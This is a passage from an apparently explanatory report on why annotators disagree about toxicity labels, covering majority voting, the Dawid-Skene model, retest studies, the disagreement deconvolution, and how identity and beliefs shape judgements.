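A fairer version of the random-error hypothesis lets the error rate vary. If it varies only because some comments are harder than others, annotators should still contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. If it also varies because some people are more careless, annotators should on average contradict themselves slightly less often than they contradict each other. For example, if half the annotators err 5% of the time and half err 25%, two random annotators contradict each other 25.5% of the time, but the average annotator contradicts themselves 23.5% of the time. A gap of a point or two between the rates is therefore weak evidence of real differences of opinion.

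### Why majority voting depends on it

If each annotator independently errs 15% of the time, a majority of five is right 97.3% of the time and a majority of eleven 99.7%. In that case, there is a strong reason to pay for more annotators and keep only the majority label.

Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but 15% of people find a certain comment toxic every time they read it and the other 85% never do. The arithmetic is the same, but 97.3% is now the chance that a majority of a random panel of five will label the comment non-toxic, and 99.7% is the chance for a panel of eleven. Paying for more annotators now makes the minority's view more likely to disappear from the dataset, without making the label more accurate.

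### Allowing for biased annotators

Majority voting counts every annotator equally, although some are more careful or stricter than others. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) offers a better method for cases where several doctors question the same patient and nobody knows the patient's true answer. Its model gives each doctor a separate set of error rates for each true answer.

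For toxicity labels, the model estimates two rates for each annotator: how often they flag truly toxic comments and how often they flag truly harmless ones. A strict annotator has a high rate for both. The rates and the true labels are both unknown, and estimating either requires the other, so the EM algorithm alternates between them. It can start by treating the majority labels as true, estimate each annotator's rates from them, use those rates to revise the labels, and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

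Once the rates are known, the probability that a comment is toxic follows from Bayes's rule:

probability of toxic ∝ share of toxic comments × each annotator's chance of giving their label if the comment is toxic

The same product is then calculated for "not toxic", and dividing each product by the sum of the two gives the probability of each label. Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* gives an example in which the model's label differs from the majority's. The example has two unnamed categories, which are called "toxic" and "not toxic" here. Overall, 20% of comments are toxic.

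| Annotator | Flags toxic comments | Flags harmless comments | Label for this comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Toxic |
| B | 65% | 30% | Toxic |
| C | 90% | 20% | Not toxic |

For "toxic" the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For "not toxic" it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The comment therefore has only an 11% probability of being toxic, although two of the three annotators said it was. A and B flag so many harmless comments that their votes together favour "toxic" by only about 4 to 1. C rarely misses a toxic comment, so C's vote favours "not toxic" by 8 to 1.

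The model also removes the influence of spammers. Someone who answers "toxic" 90% of the time whatever the comment has the same rate for toxic and non-toxic comments, so their vote doesn't affect the model's estimate of whether a comment is toxic.

Although flexible, the Dawid-Skene model still assumes one true label per comment. If an annotator sincerely has a low threshold for toxicity, the model estimates a high false-alarm rate for that person. It may estimate the person's severity very accurately, but it treats the severity as error and corrects for it. The model also assumes that annotators err independently given the true label. Annotators who share an opinion violate this assumption, and if they are the larger group, the model will tend to infer true labels that match their opinion.

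Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, demonstrated this with simulated data. They created 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and gave each of 500 items five labels. The two groups held opposite opinions on some items. Majority voting, the Dawid-Skene model and three later models all recovered the majority's opinion well, but they got worse at recovering the minority's as the contested items became more common.

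Their own model, NUTMEG, estimates one true label per group and how often each annotator departs from it. It recovered both groups' opinions, but the minority's less accurately, mainly because it had too few labels from that group. With five labels per item, about a third of items get no label from a group that makes up 20% of annotators. NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the older model it most resembles.

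NUTMEG's success in the simulation is unsurprising because the simulation followed the model's own assumptions. The model effectively treats disagreement within each group, rather than across the whole population, as random error, so it still counts anyone who consistently disagrees with their own group as unreliable. This matters for toxicity because members of the same community agreed little about reclaimed slurs in the study by Chance and colleagues.

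### Asking the same person twice

The most direct test of the hypothesis is to have annotators label the same comments again, but researchers rarely do this. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Only one of these dealt with abusive language.

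Two retest studies used labels similar to toxicity. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had bilingual crowd workers label 96 texts as hateful or not, in English and German, and repeat the task two to eight weeks later. The results cover the 22 people who completed both rounds and passed every attention check. People were no less consistent when they saw a text in the other language the second time.

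In *Consistency is Key*, 16 crowd workers labelled 50 items for each of four tasks and labelled them again after two weeks. The tasks were to spot offensive language, judge sentiment, decide whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), and decide whether an expression refers to something (anaphora). The researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed a lot. The table shows how often people changed their own answer and how often two people's answers differed, with the bilingual study in the top row.

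| Task | Contradicted themselves | Contradicted each other |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 25.5% | 35.8% |
| Offensive language | 25.6% | 31.7% |
| Sentiment | 30.8% | 36.4% |
| Entailment | 27.4% | 41.4% |
| Anaphora | 19.5% | 23.8% |

On every task, people contradicted each other more than they contradicted themselves, which is evidence against the random-error hypothesis. Unequal carelessness could explain perhaps two or three points of the ten-point gap for hate speech, but almost none of the six-point gap for offensive language, because those 16 annotators were all about equally consistent. The six-point gap is still very uncertain because it comes from so few people and comments.

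The table is also evidence against treating every dissenting label as an opinion. For offensive language, people changed their own answers four fifths as often as they disagreed with somebody else. Much of the apparent disagreement between two people would also have appeared between one person's answers on two different days.

The largest gap is for entailment, which many researchers regard as fairly objective. Abercrombie and colleagues had predicted more stable disagreement on social tasks such as offensive language, but did not find it. At least on these hard items, people also differ consistently on questions that are not matters of taste.

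In the hate speech study, individual annotators' self-agreement ranged from 20% to 91.6%, a spread that averages don't show. Carelessness can't easily explain the 20%, since an annotator who labelled by coin flip would agree with themselves about half the time. A large shift in threshold could explain it, for example if the annotator called nearly everything hateful in one round and only the clearest cases in the other.

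Even the majority verdict of the 22 annotators changed on about 12% of the texts. If every annotator had a 15% chance of missing a true label on every text, the majority verdict of a group that size would hardly ever change, so some of the texts must have divided the annotators almost evenly.

### Can a retest sort individual comments?

A retest might also show why annotators disagree about a particular comment. If they contradict each other but not themselves, they probably hold different views. If they also contradict themselves, the comment may be ambiguous, or the annotators may be careless. In *Consistency is Key*, 18% of the offensive-language items fit the first pattern and 30% fit the second.

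The researchers checked this by having two colleagues read the items and label each one subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. These labels had no detectable relation to the retest results. But the two colleagues barely agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.26 for offensive language, so their labels may have been too unreliable to test the idea. Sixteen annotators are also too few to classify single comments. When 75% of them repeat their answer, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way. Retests of this size can estimate how much of a dataset's disagreement is stable, but they can't reliably identify which comments produce it.

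### Are changes of mind random?

Retests of other subjective tasks show similar levels of inconsistency. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) describes a project in which annotators labelled social influence in texts and later relabelled some of the same texts. Agreement between their earlier and later labels averaged an alpha of 0.44. Non-experts agreed with their own earlier labels at 0.39 and with each other at 0.29, while the figures for experts were 0.51 and about 0.4. The annotators had gained practice in between, so some of the changes may have been improvements.

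Practice may also explain an odd result from *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), in which two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, higher than either annotator's correlation with their own first scores. This suggests that the first round's disagreement was far from stable. But the researchers deliberately included texts with large initial differences in score, where at least one first score was likely to be unusual. Scores for such texts are more likely to change the second time, even if the annotators learned nothing from practice.

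People can also shift their threshold for a whole day's work. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged, among other things, whether a figure of speech in research papers was annoying. On 80 hidden repeats, one annotator gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. One of the two called 5.6% of the examples from recent papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another batch on a different day, with no trend within either batch. Such a shift pushes many labels in the same direction, which violates the assumption that errors are independent.

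Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, found structure even in a single reader's changes. An expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "negotiation" or "return", then repeated the task twice, at intervals of between five weeks and ten months. The segment boundaries stayed much the same, but the labels had a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29, although the expert had invented the labelling scheme. In two of the myths, the expert tended to go through much the same functions but start them one step earlier or later. One person reading myths differs greatly from a crowd judging comments, and Shvets devised the test for this pattern after noticing it. Still, the study shows that a changed label can reflect a shifted boundary between neighbouring categories, as when an annotator moves a borderline comment from "toxic" to "hard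 to say".

The pattern of confusion can sometimes distinguish carelessness from real difficulty without a retest. In a collection of Setswana political texts, annotators mostly confused "negative" with "neutral", and did so in every batch. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) attributes this to indirect criticism, which can pass for a statement of fact. In the later batches, agreement fell because annotators confused every pair of labels more often. The paper attributes this to "autopilot labelling", and tired or hurried annotators would be expected to make errors like these.

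Annotators also show consistent individual patterns across different items. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a program to identify which of four annotators had written a label and its explanation. It was right 57% of the time when given one example, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time when given the average of fifty examples by the same person. The program may owe much of its accuracy to differences in writing style, which need not affect anyone's verdict, but the annotators also differed in how often they used each label.

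Agreement can even fall below chance, which independent errors would produce only by luck. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated a chatbot's replies about mental health. Their alpha was −0.20 on whether the replies kept to proper boundaries and included ethical disclaimers. The paper attributes this to principled differences between clinical approaches. Alpha could also be negative if one expert scored every reply more severely than another, which would be systematic disagreement too.

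### The disagreement deconvolution

If labels mix settled judgements with slips, we should be able to estimate and remove the slips. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) do this for whole datasets in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. They define an annotator's primary label as the one the annotator would give most often if they labelled the same comment many times without remembering their earlier answers. Annotators can have different primary labels for the same comment, so a comment can have several right answers.

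Let *p* be the probability that an annotator gives a label other than their primary one. When someone labels a comment twice, their answers match if both are primary, with probability (1 − *p*)², or if both are slips, with probability *p*². The rate of self-disagreement is therefore

*r* = 1 − (1 − *p*)² − *p*² = 2*p* − 2*p*²

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) ÷ 2

The hate speech retest above had an *r* of 0.255, which gives a *p* of exactly 0.15. The voting example had the same *p*, but here it measures how often people depart from their own view rather than from a common truth.

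The next step is to correct the vote on each comment. Let *s* be the share of labels that say "toxic", and *t* the share of annotators whose primary label is "toxic". A "toxic" label comes either from someone in that group who did not slip, or from someone outside it who did:

*s* = *t*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *t*)*p*

so

*t* = (*s* − *p*) ÷ (1 − 2*p*)

If the formula gives a negative share, the method sets it to zero. The method keeps every label as an opinion only in the extreme case where nobody slips, which leaves the vote unchanged. If slips are more common than dissenting labels, it reaches the opposite extreme, counting all dissent as error and giving the same result as majority voting.

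Gordon and colleagues applied this to the Civil Comments data, in which annotators had given repeat answers 100,696 times. Few comments had enough repeats for a separate estimate, so the researchers grouped comments by how people had voted and estimated *p* for each group. Their worked example is a comment that six of ten annotators called toxic. In its group, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so *p* is 0.176. The formula gives

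(0.6 − 0.176) ÷ (1 − 0.352) = 0.65

for "toxic" and 0.35 for "not toxic". The correction has widened the vote from 60–40 to about 65–35.

The paper prints 54%, 28% and 18% instead. It reserves about 18% for non-primary labels and splits the remaining 82% in a ratio of 65 to 35. The researchers build the new test set by drawing ten labels per comment and discarding any draws from the 18%, so the balance between toxic and not toxic comes out the same.

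By the same reasoning, if two people's labels differ at a rate *d* and everyone slips equally often, their settled judgements differ at a rate of (*d* − *r*) ÷ (1 − 2*r*). For the two retests, this gives estimates of about one text in five for hate speech and one in eight for offensive language. Raw labels overstate the disagreement considerably, but much of it remains after the correction.

### What a perfect classifier would score

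Gordon and colleagues then asked how well a classifier would do if it always predicted the majority label. It would get a perfect score on an ordinary test set, but they compared it instead with individual annotators' stable judgements, as estimated by the deconvolution.

One of their measures is ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the new test set, each case is one annotator's judgement, so the same comment can appear as both toxic and harmless.

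The perfect predictor of majority labels had an ROC AUC of 0.734, a precision of 0.774 and a recall of 0.494. When the majority called a comment toxic, about 77% of settled judgements agreed. But about half of all settled "toxic" judgements concerned comments that the majority had called harmless. Predicting majority labels more accurately would not help the people who made those judgements.

The researchers got similar results when they trained a real classifier, using a popular design from Kaggle, the website that hosted Jigsaw's competitions. Its ROC AUC fell from 0.973 on the usual test set to 0.726 on the new one, and its recall fell from 0.827 to 0.499.

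The fall in ROC AUC from 0.973 to 0.726 probably overstates the problem. The 0.973 must come from graded scores, because a classifier that gives only yes-or-no answers and finds 82.7% of toxic comments cannot score above 0.914. But the 0.726 is close to what yes-or-no answers with the reported precision and recall would produce. If the researchers rounded the scores to yes or no for the second test, the rounding caused some of the fall.

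A classifier could beat 0.734, although the paper presents it as a ceiling. A predictor of majority labels gives the same score to a comment that 40% of people find toxic and to one that nobody does. A classifier that predicted the share of people who find each comment toxic would rank the first comment higher. Predicting the majority label does give the highest possible accuracy, because no other single answer to a comment would match more people's judgements.

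The published figures imply that the perfect predictor would agree with roughly 90% of all settled judgements. Because most people find most comments harmless, a classifier that never flagged anything would agree with about 85%, so the 90% figure is less impressive than it looks next to 0.734.

Gordon and colleagues also ran this test on other tasks, measuring accuracy. A perfect predictor of majority labels scored 99.7% for choosing the right sense of a word, 91.1% for recognising objects in small images, 79.5% for rating adult content and 62.6% for judging the credibility of news articles. They conclude that disagreement affects classic machine-learning tasks far less than social ones. This is clearly true of word senses but less clearly true of images, where one settled judgement in eleven departs from the majority. Toxicity would have a similar overall accuracy to image recognition, but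 its disagreement is concentrated on the comments a moderator most needs to judge.

### How far to trust the correction

The researchers could check their method on a small part of the data, the 2,662 cases (covering 577 comments) where an annotator had labelled the same comment at least three times. They took each annotator's most frequent answer as the primary label, then gave the method only one randomly chosen answer per annotator. The correction moved accuracy 27% closer to the value based on primary labels and ROC AUC 36% closer, leaving well over half the gap in both.

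The estimate of *p* itself was more accurate. Annotators in this subset departed from their most frequent answer about 10% of the time, and the method estimated 11%. Much of the remaining gap may come from the small number of labels per comment, since the method treats six votes out of ten as if exactly 60% of annotators would say "toxic".

Many datasets contain no repeated labels. For these, Gordon and colleagues use a technique from recommendation systems that predicts each person's answers from those of people with similar answer patterns, and they treat the labels it fails to predict as random errors. But someone with consistent, unusual opinions is also hard to predict, so that person's views can be counted as errors. On Civil Comments, the technique put *p* at 0.163, compared with 0.122 from actual repeats, and the higher estimate alone raised the perfect predictor's ROC AUC from 0.734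 to 0.806.

When annotators label an item again, they may remember their earlier answer and repeat it. That makes *r* too low, so the correction removes too little and some slips are counted as settled opinions. To reduce this risk, Abercrombie and colleagues waited at least two weeks before asking annotators to label items again, and they warn that most researchers who collect repeats do so within one session. Memory may help explain the high consistency in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), where five members of a research team labelled toxic posts and averaged 86% to 91%, although the team was too small for firm conclusions. Closer supervision may also improve consistency. The bilingual study found that its crowd workers agreed with themselves at a kappa of 0.49, and cites earlier work in which more closely supervised experts reached 0.89 when labelling abusive language.

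Waiting longer creates the opposite problem, because people may really change their minds. An annotator who has since learned what a slur means, or has followed a public argument about it, will look inconsistent even though both answers were sincere.

Some people also have no settled judgement. If an annotator would call a comment toxic 55% of the time, their primary label is "toxic", and the method treats it the same as a firm conviction. As Gordon and colleagues acknowledge, such a person might accept either verdict. The adjusted scores will then penalise a classifier too heavily for disagreeing with the primary label.

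The hardest case is a misreading that an annotator repeats, because a retest makes it look like a settled judgement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) gives the example of two annotators who both consider sarcasm offensive and who read the remark "Whatever you say, boss." One of them regularly misses subtle sarcasm. If that annotator marks the remark harmless today and again next month, the label is stable but wrong by the annotator's own standard. The people who labelled Civil Comments were especially exposed to this problem because they saw each reply without the comment it answered, and labelling the reply again would not have supplied that comment.

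## How judgements vary with identity, experience and belief

Some disagreement about toxicity remains when annotators judge the same comments again, so careless mistakes don't explain all of it. The more closely the remaining differences follow traits such as age, race or politics, the better a developer can predict them and recruit annotators to match a site's users. Most such traits predict toxicity judgements only weakly. Annotators' beliefs about the subject of a comment can predict a good deal more, at least when the subject is race.

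### Odds ratios from a large survey

Kumar and colleagues used their survey of 17,280 Americans to estimate how various traits changed the odds that a participant would rate a comment "moderately toxic" or worse, with the other traits held constant. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 29% means odds of 0.29 ÷ 0.71, or 0.41.

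The odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for everyone else (an odds ratio of 1.64). If the others rate 29% of comments as toxic, which is about the survey average, their odds are 0.41. The odds for LGBTQ+ participants are then 0.41 × 1.64 = 0.67, which is a probability of 0.67 ÷ 1.67, or 40%. In this example, LGBTQ+ participants are about 39% more likely to rate a comment as toxic, not 64% as the odds ratio might suggest.

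| Trait | Compared with | Odds ratio | A rate of 29% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Not important | 1.84 | 43% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 40% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 38% |
| Advanced degree | High school | 1.37 | 36% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 35% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 | 34% |
| Ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 32% |
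| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 | 29% |
| Female | Male | 0.95 | 28% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 | 24% |

The ratios for women and conservatives are too close to 1 to count as real differences. Non-binary participants had a ratio of 0.71 compared with men, but they made up only 1% of the sample, and this difference was not significant either.

The two largest odds ratios are for religious and LGBTQ+ participants, two groups that often disagree about what people should be allowed to say. The ratios are averaged over all the comments, so they show only that both groups objected more often. The two groups may well have objected to different comments.

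Being a target of toxic content was associated with stricter ratings (1.48), and having witnessed it with more lenient ones (0.78). Participants answered both questions after rating the comments, and people who readily call things toxic may also be more likely to count an unpleasant reply as abuse. That could explain part of the 1.48 but not the 0.78, because the same habit would make strict participants report witnessing more toxic content. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who have seen worse may become desensitised. Most targets have presumably witnessed toxic content too, and for them the two effects largely cancel out (1.48 × 0.78 = 1.15).

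Some opinions predicted toxicity judgements about as strongly as identity did. Participants who thought the sender was mainly responsible for dealing with toxic content had 0.62 times the odds of rating a comment toxic compared with those who thought bystanders were, a gap about as large as the one between LGBTQ+ participants and other participants.

### African American and LGBTQ annotators

The low ratio for ethnic minorities (1.13) combines several minorities and a wide range of comments, most of which were probably unrelated to any of these groups. Identity might matter more when a comment concerns the annotator's own group.

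Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, tested whether judgements vary with annotators' identity. They used 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, selected so that a third mentioned Black people, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and a third mentioned neither. Each comment was labelled by five African American annotators, five LGBTQ annotators and a control group of five who belonged to neither group. The annotators rated comments −2 for "very toxic", −1 for "toxic", 0 for "unsure" or 1 for "not toxic". Dutta and colleagues later compared these 2022 labels with the original ones.

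The average scores of the African American and control annotators differed by a point or more on 12.4% of comments, and those of the LGBTQ and control annotators on 12.5%. Two panels of five can differ this much by chance. If every annotator, whatever their group, had a 30% chance of calling a certain comment toxic and otherwise called it not toxic, the averages of two panels would differ by a point or more about 8% of the time. With a 50% chance, they would differ that much 11% of the time. Many of the 25,500 comments must have been less divisive than that, so the 12% probably includes some real differences between the groups. But a good part of it would also appear between two panels from the same group.

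The study's own regressions give a weaker and more mixed result than later papers tend to report. Dutta and colleagues summarise the study as showing that the two minority groups found more toxicity. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) cites it as showing that groups such as LGBTQ people tend to find attacks on themselves more toxic. The table shows each group's odds of applying a label, compared with the control group's.

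| Label | LGBTQ annotators | African American annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Identity attack | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Insult | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Profanity | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Threat | 1.22 | 1.40 |

The African American annotators' ratio for toxicity is not significantly different from 1. The LGBTQ annotators' ratio is, but the difference is tiny. If the control group called 20% of comments toxic, the LGBTQ group would call 20.7% toxic. Only the ratios for threats are far from 1, and threats are rare.

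Even the statistical significance of the small ratios is doubtful. The regression seems to have included annotators and comments only as ID numbers, without estimating a separate effect for each. If so, a strict annotator's many labels count as independent evidence that the whole group is strict, which makes the margins of error too narrow.

When the groups' average ratings of a comment differed by a point or more, the control group was more often the stricter one. Goyal and colleagues report that, among such comments, the control group found 7.2% toxic and the African American group 4.5%. In the same comparison with LGBTQ annotators, the control group found 6.6% toxic and the LGBTQ group 5.3%.

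These percentages make sense as shares of all 25,500 comments, but they can hardly be shares of the disputed comments, as the paper describes them. The highest possible score is 1, so if two groups' averages are a point or more apart, the lower one must be 0 or less. Nearly every disputed comment must therefore count as toxic for at least one of the groups. If the percentages are shares of all comments, the control group rated about 58% of the comments it sharply disputed with African American annotators as toxic, while the African American annotators rated 36% of them as toxic. For the comments sharply disputed with LGBTQ annotators, the figures were 53% for the control group and 42% for the LGBTQ annotators.

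The African American annotators were not stricter overall, contrary to the usual summary. The LGBTQ annotators were very slightly stricter overall, but in sharp disputes they were more often the lenient side. This fits the finding by Suvarna and colleagues that outsiders often saw toxicity when insiders did not.

The examples show why the direction of disagreement varies. All five control annotators but none of the African American annotators found toxicity in a sarcastic remark that somebody was "not brown enough" to be labelled a terrorist. All five African American annotators but none of the control group found it in a comment complaining that a news story had left out that the killer was black and the victims white. Four of the five control annotators labelled "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic, while no LGBTQ annotator did. The researchers took these examples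 from the 100 comments with the largest differences, so the examples are weak evidence about ordinary comments.

The study only modestly supports the idea that an annotator's identity matters most when a comment is about identity. Comments that mentioned an identity made up 71% of the sharp disputes and about 49% of the comments on which the groups' averages were equal. But the researchers had chosen about two thirds of all the comments because they mentioned an identity, so the share among the sharp disputes was not much higher than in the whole set.

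### Beliefs about race and free speech

People in the same demographic group can hold opposite beliefs, and those beliefs may influence their judgements more directly than group membership does. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021). Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans) and five contained swearing. The annotators then filled in questionnaires about their beliefs.

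For the anti-Black posts, the best predictor was a scale of racist beliefs, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities. Annotators who scored higher on this scale tended to rate the posts as less offensive (correlation −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). Squaring these correlations shows that racist beliefs accounted for about a quarter of the variation in annotators' average offensiveness ratings and about a third of the variation in their average racism ratings. People who thought that offensive speech should be free also tended to give lower ratings (−0.39 and −0.47), as did conservatives (−0.37 and −0.44). People who believed that hate speech does harm tended to give higher ones (0.45 and 0.53).

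Race and gender mattered less. On average, Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white annotators 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts.

The results for African American English were much weaker. Annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate posts in African American English as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. No belief or trait was significantly associated with how offensive annotators found these posts. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly either, although the researchers had expected them to. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents the results for the two kinds of post as if they were equally strong, stating in one sentence that racist beliefs went with lower toxicity ratings for anti-Black posts and higher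 ones for posts in African American English.

There are two reasons to discount the correlation of −0.57 somewhat. First, several of the anti-Black posts express the beliefs that the scale measures. In one, the writer asks why there is no white history month, and in another, the writer plays down anti-Black racism because Italians were once treated badly too. Someone who agrees with a post is unlikely to call it racist, so the correlation partly measures agreement with the posts. Second, each annotator's rating was an average over five posts, which removes much of the random error that affects a single label.

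The researchers' second study was closer to ordinary annotation. In it, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, with six annotators per post. Racist beliefs again went with lower ratings of anti-Black posts, but the coefficients were only −0.13 for offensiveness and −0.19 for racism. (They come from a different kind of model and a one-question version of the scale, so the drop is hard to interpret exactly.)

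Conservatives in this study rated posts in African American English as more offensive (an association of 0.14) and more racist (0.21). It is unclear how much of this effect came from the dialect itself, because the posts could also contain swearing and slurs. The first study found that conservatives and traditionalists were more offended by swearing, and in the second, the association with conservatism was strongest (0.47) for ratings of racism in posts containing a reclaimed form of the n-word.

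Views on free speech are also hard to separate from views on the people being insulted. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, describe earlier work by Roussos and Dovidio, who found that people with more anti-Black prejudice tended to invoke free speech when the target of hate speech was Black. People with little prejudice considered an act less protected when its target was Black than when the target was white. An annotator's stated principle about free speech may therefore depend partly on who the target is.

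Sang and Stanton surveyed 170 annotators and report that judgements of hate speech varied with age and personality. But their survey used one hateful post and one neutral post, so nobody can tell from it whether older annotators judge hate speech differently or only judged the one hateful post differently.

### Experts and amateurs

Experience of a subject can also change how people label content about it. Waseem (2016) compared amateur annotators with feminist and antiracist activists, whom he treated as experts. According to Goyal and colleagues, the amateurs were more likely to label content as racist or sexist by mistake. Chance and colleagues report that the amateurs labelled more text as hate speech, even though both groups had received training.

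A "mistake" here means a label that differs from the judgement of the activists, who may have had blind spots too. Goyal and colleagues cite later work by Davidson and colleagues, in which a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets associated with Black authors as sexist at nearly twice the rate of those associated with white authors.

Experts can also be much stricter than a crowd, as *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) found when it compared the two groups' judgements of the safety of chatbots' replies. The 350 conversations came from people who had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unacceptable. After the researchers removed 19 annotators for careless work, the crowd consisted of 104 Americans, each of whom had judged every conversation. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy, and a single "yes"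 counted as a verdict of "unsafe".

The experts and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34% of the conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. The experts were in-house staff who help write the safety guidelines, so they probably applied rules that the crowd didn't know. In Waseem's study, the experts' knowledge may have helped them recognise harmless uses of charged language. In both studies, "expert" describes what the annotators knew, which need not make their labels consistently stricter or more lenient.

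DICES is unusually good for comparing groups because they all judged the same conversations. Which racial group agreed most among themselves depended on the measure used. It was Latino annotators by a chance-corrected measure and white annotators by two measures of how concentrated the votes were. Each racial group had only 13 to 25 members, so a few unusual people could change its result. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic traits influence judgements of safety more than others, but acknowledge that they could not fully separate sincere differences from error.

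### Differences between countries

Most of this evidence comes from the United States. A second part of DICES has 990 conversations, each rated 60 to 70 times by annotators in the United States and India. For toxicity itself, the widest comparison is *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), which had 4,309 participants in 21 countries. Each participant rated the offensiveness of 40 comments, out of 4,554 taken from Jigsaw's datasets. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment.

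Annotators from China, Brazil and Egypt gave significantly different ratings from those from other countries. The researchers chose half the comments because the original annotators tended to disagree about them, so the differences between countries would probably be smaller on ordinary comments.

Language is the main difficulty in interpreting these results. All the comments were in English, and participants had assessed their own English. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose "I do not understand this message" about 6% of the time, though one might expect people in countries where English is a foreign language to choose it most. The figure was 3% in Latin America and the Arab countries, and 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the region that includes China.

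Americans and Australians answered more often than Brazilians that a comment made no sense to them, though they are unlikely to understand English comments less well. They may be more willing to admit that they don't understand. If so, some ratings from other countries are guesses about comments the annotators had not fully understood, and part of the difference between countries reflects comprehension. Women also chose this answer more often than men (5% against 3%). Davani and colleagues removed these answers before the rest of their analysis, as most projects do, which excluded slightly more answers from some groups than from others.

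The participants also completed a questionnaire about six moral values, such as care for others, equality and respect for authority. Davani and colleagues argue that people in different regions can hold similar values, and that differences in values help explain why people from the same country disagree.

### Disagreement within groups

The study of reclaimed slurs by Chance and colleagues suggests that members of the same group can apply different standards, since overall alphas ranged from 0.06 to 0.21. Participants agreed most on whether a use was derogatory, with alphas of 0.19 for the n-word, 0.27 for the f-word and 0.33 for the b-word. Alphas were between 0.17 and 0.20 on whether a moderation system should report the post if the writer belonged to the community.

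One alpha value is misleadingly low. When participants imagined that an outsider had written the posts with the n-word, their alpha for reporting them was −0.06, which looks like complete disagreement. Perspective scored all these posts at 0.40 or more, and its scores were close to the share of participants who wanted each post reported, so most participants probably said "yes" to most posts. When nearly everybody gives the same answer, the expected disagreement is so small that a few exceptions bring alpha down to zero or below.

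Chance and colleagues' study of six people shows that members of a community can disagree, even when they share an interest in AI research. The sample was small and not meant to be representative, so it can't show how much a whole community disagrees.

### The ecological fallacy

Inferring what a person thinks from their group's average is an ecological fallacy, which Robinson described in 1950. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, for example, LGBTQ+ participants were more likely than others to rate a comment as toxic, at about 40% against 29% in the illustration above. Yet a guess that a particular LGBTQ+ participant would call a random comment toxic would be wrong about 60% of the time.

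Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether group membership helps to predict individual labels. They trained a model on 111,780 labels from 5,002 of the survey's participants, with a separate output for each person so that it could learn each person's labelling habits. They then added a layer shared by everyone in the same group, such as all women or everyone aged 25 to 34. As a control, they repeated this with people assigned to groups at random.

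Using the real gender groups did not significantly improve the model's score, which is the average of the F1 scores for toxic and non-toxic labels on a scale of 0 to 100. For men, the model scored 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with the real gender groups and 67.6 with random groups. For women, the corresponding scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. Grouping by age, education or sexual orientation gave no significant gains either.

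The paper reports that 70% of the labels were toxic, but other analyses of the survey put the share near 30%, so the two categories have probably been swapped. This shouldn't affect the comparison, because the measure weights both categories equally.

The experiment shows that demographic traits add nothing measurable once the model has learned from about 17 labels by each person, because those labels already reflect whatever effect the person's gender or age has on their judgements. The traits may still help predict the judgements of somebody who has not labelled anything yet. Orlikowski and colleagues also expect that information about groups would help more if the comments were about those groups, which few of the survey's comments were.

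### Separating the annotator from the text

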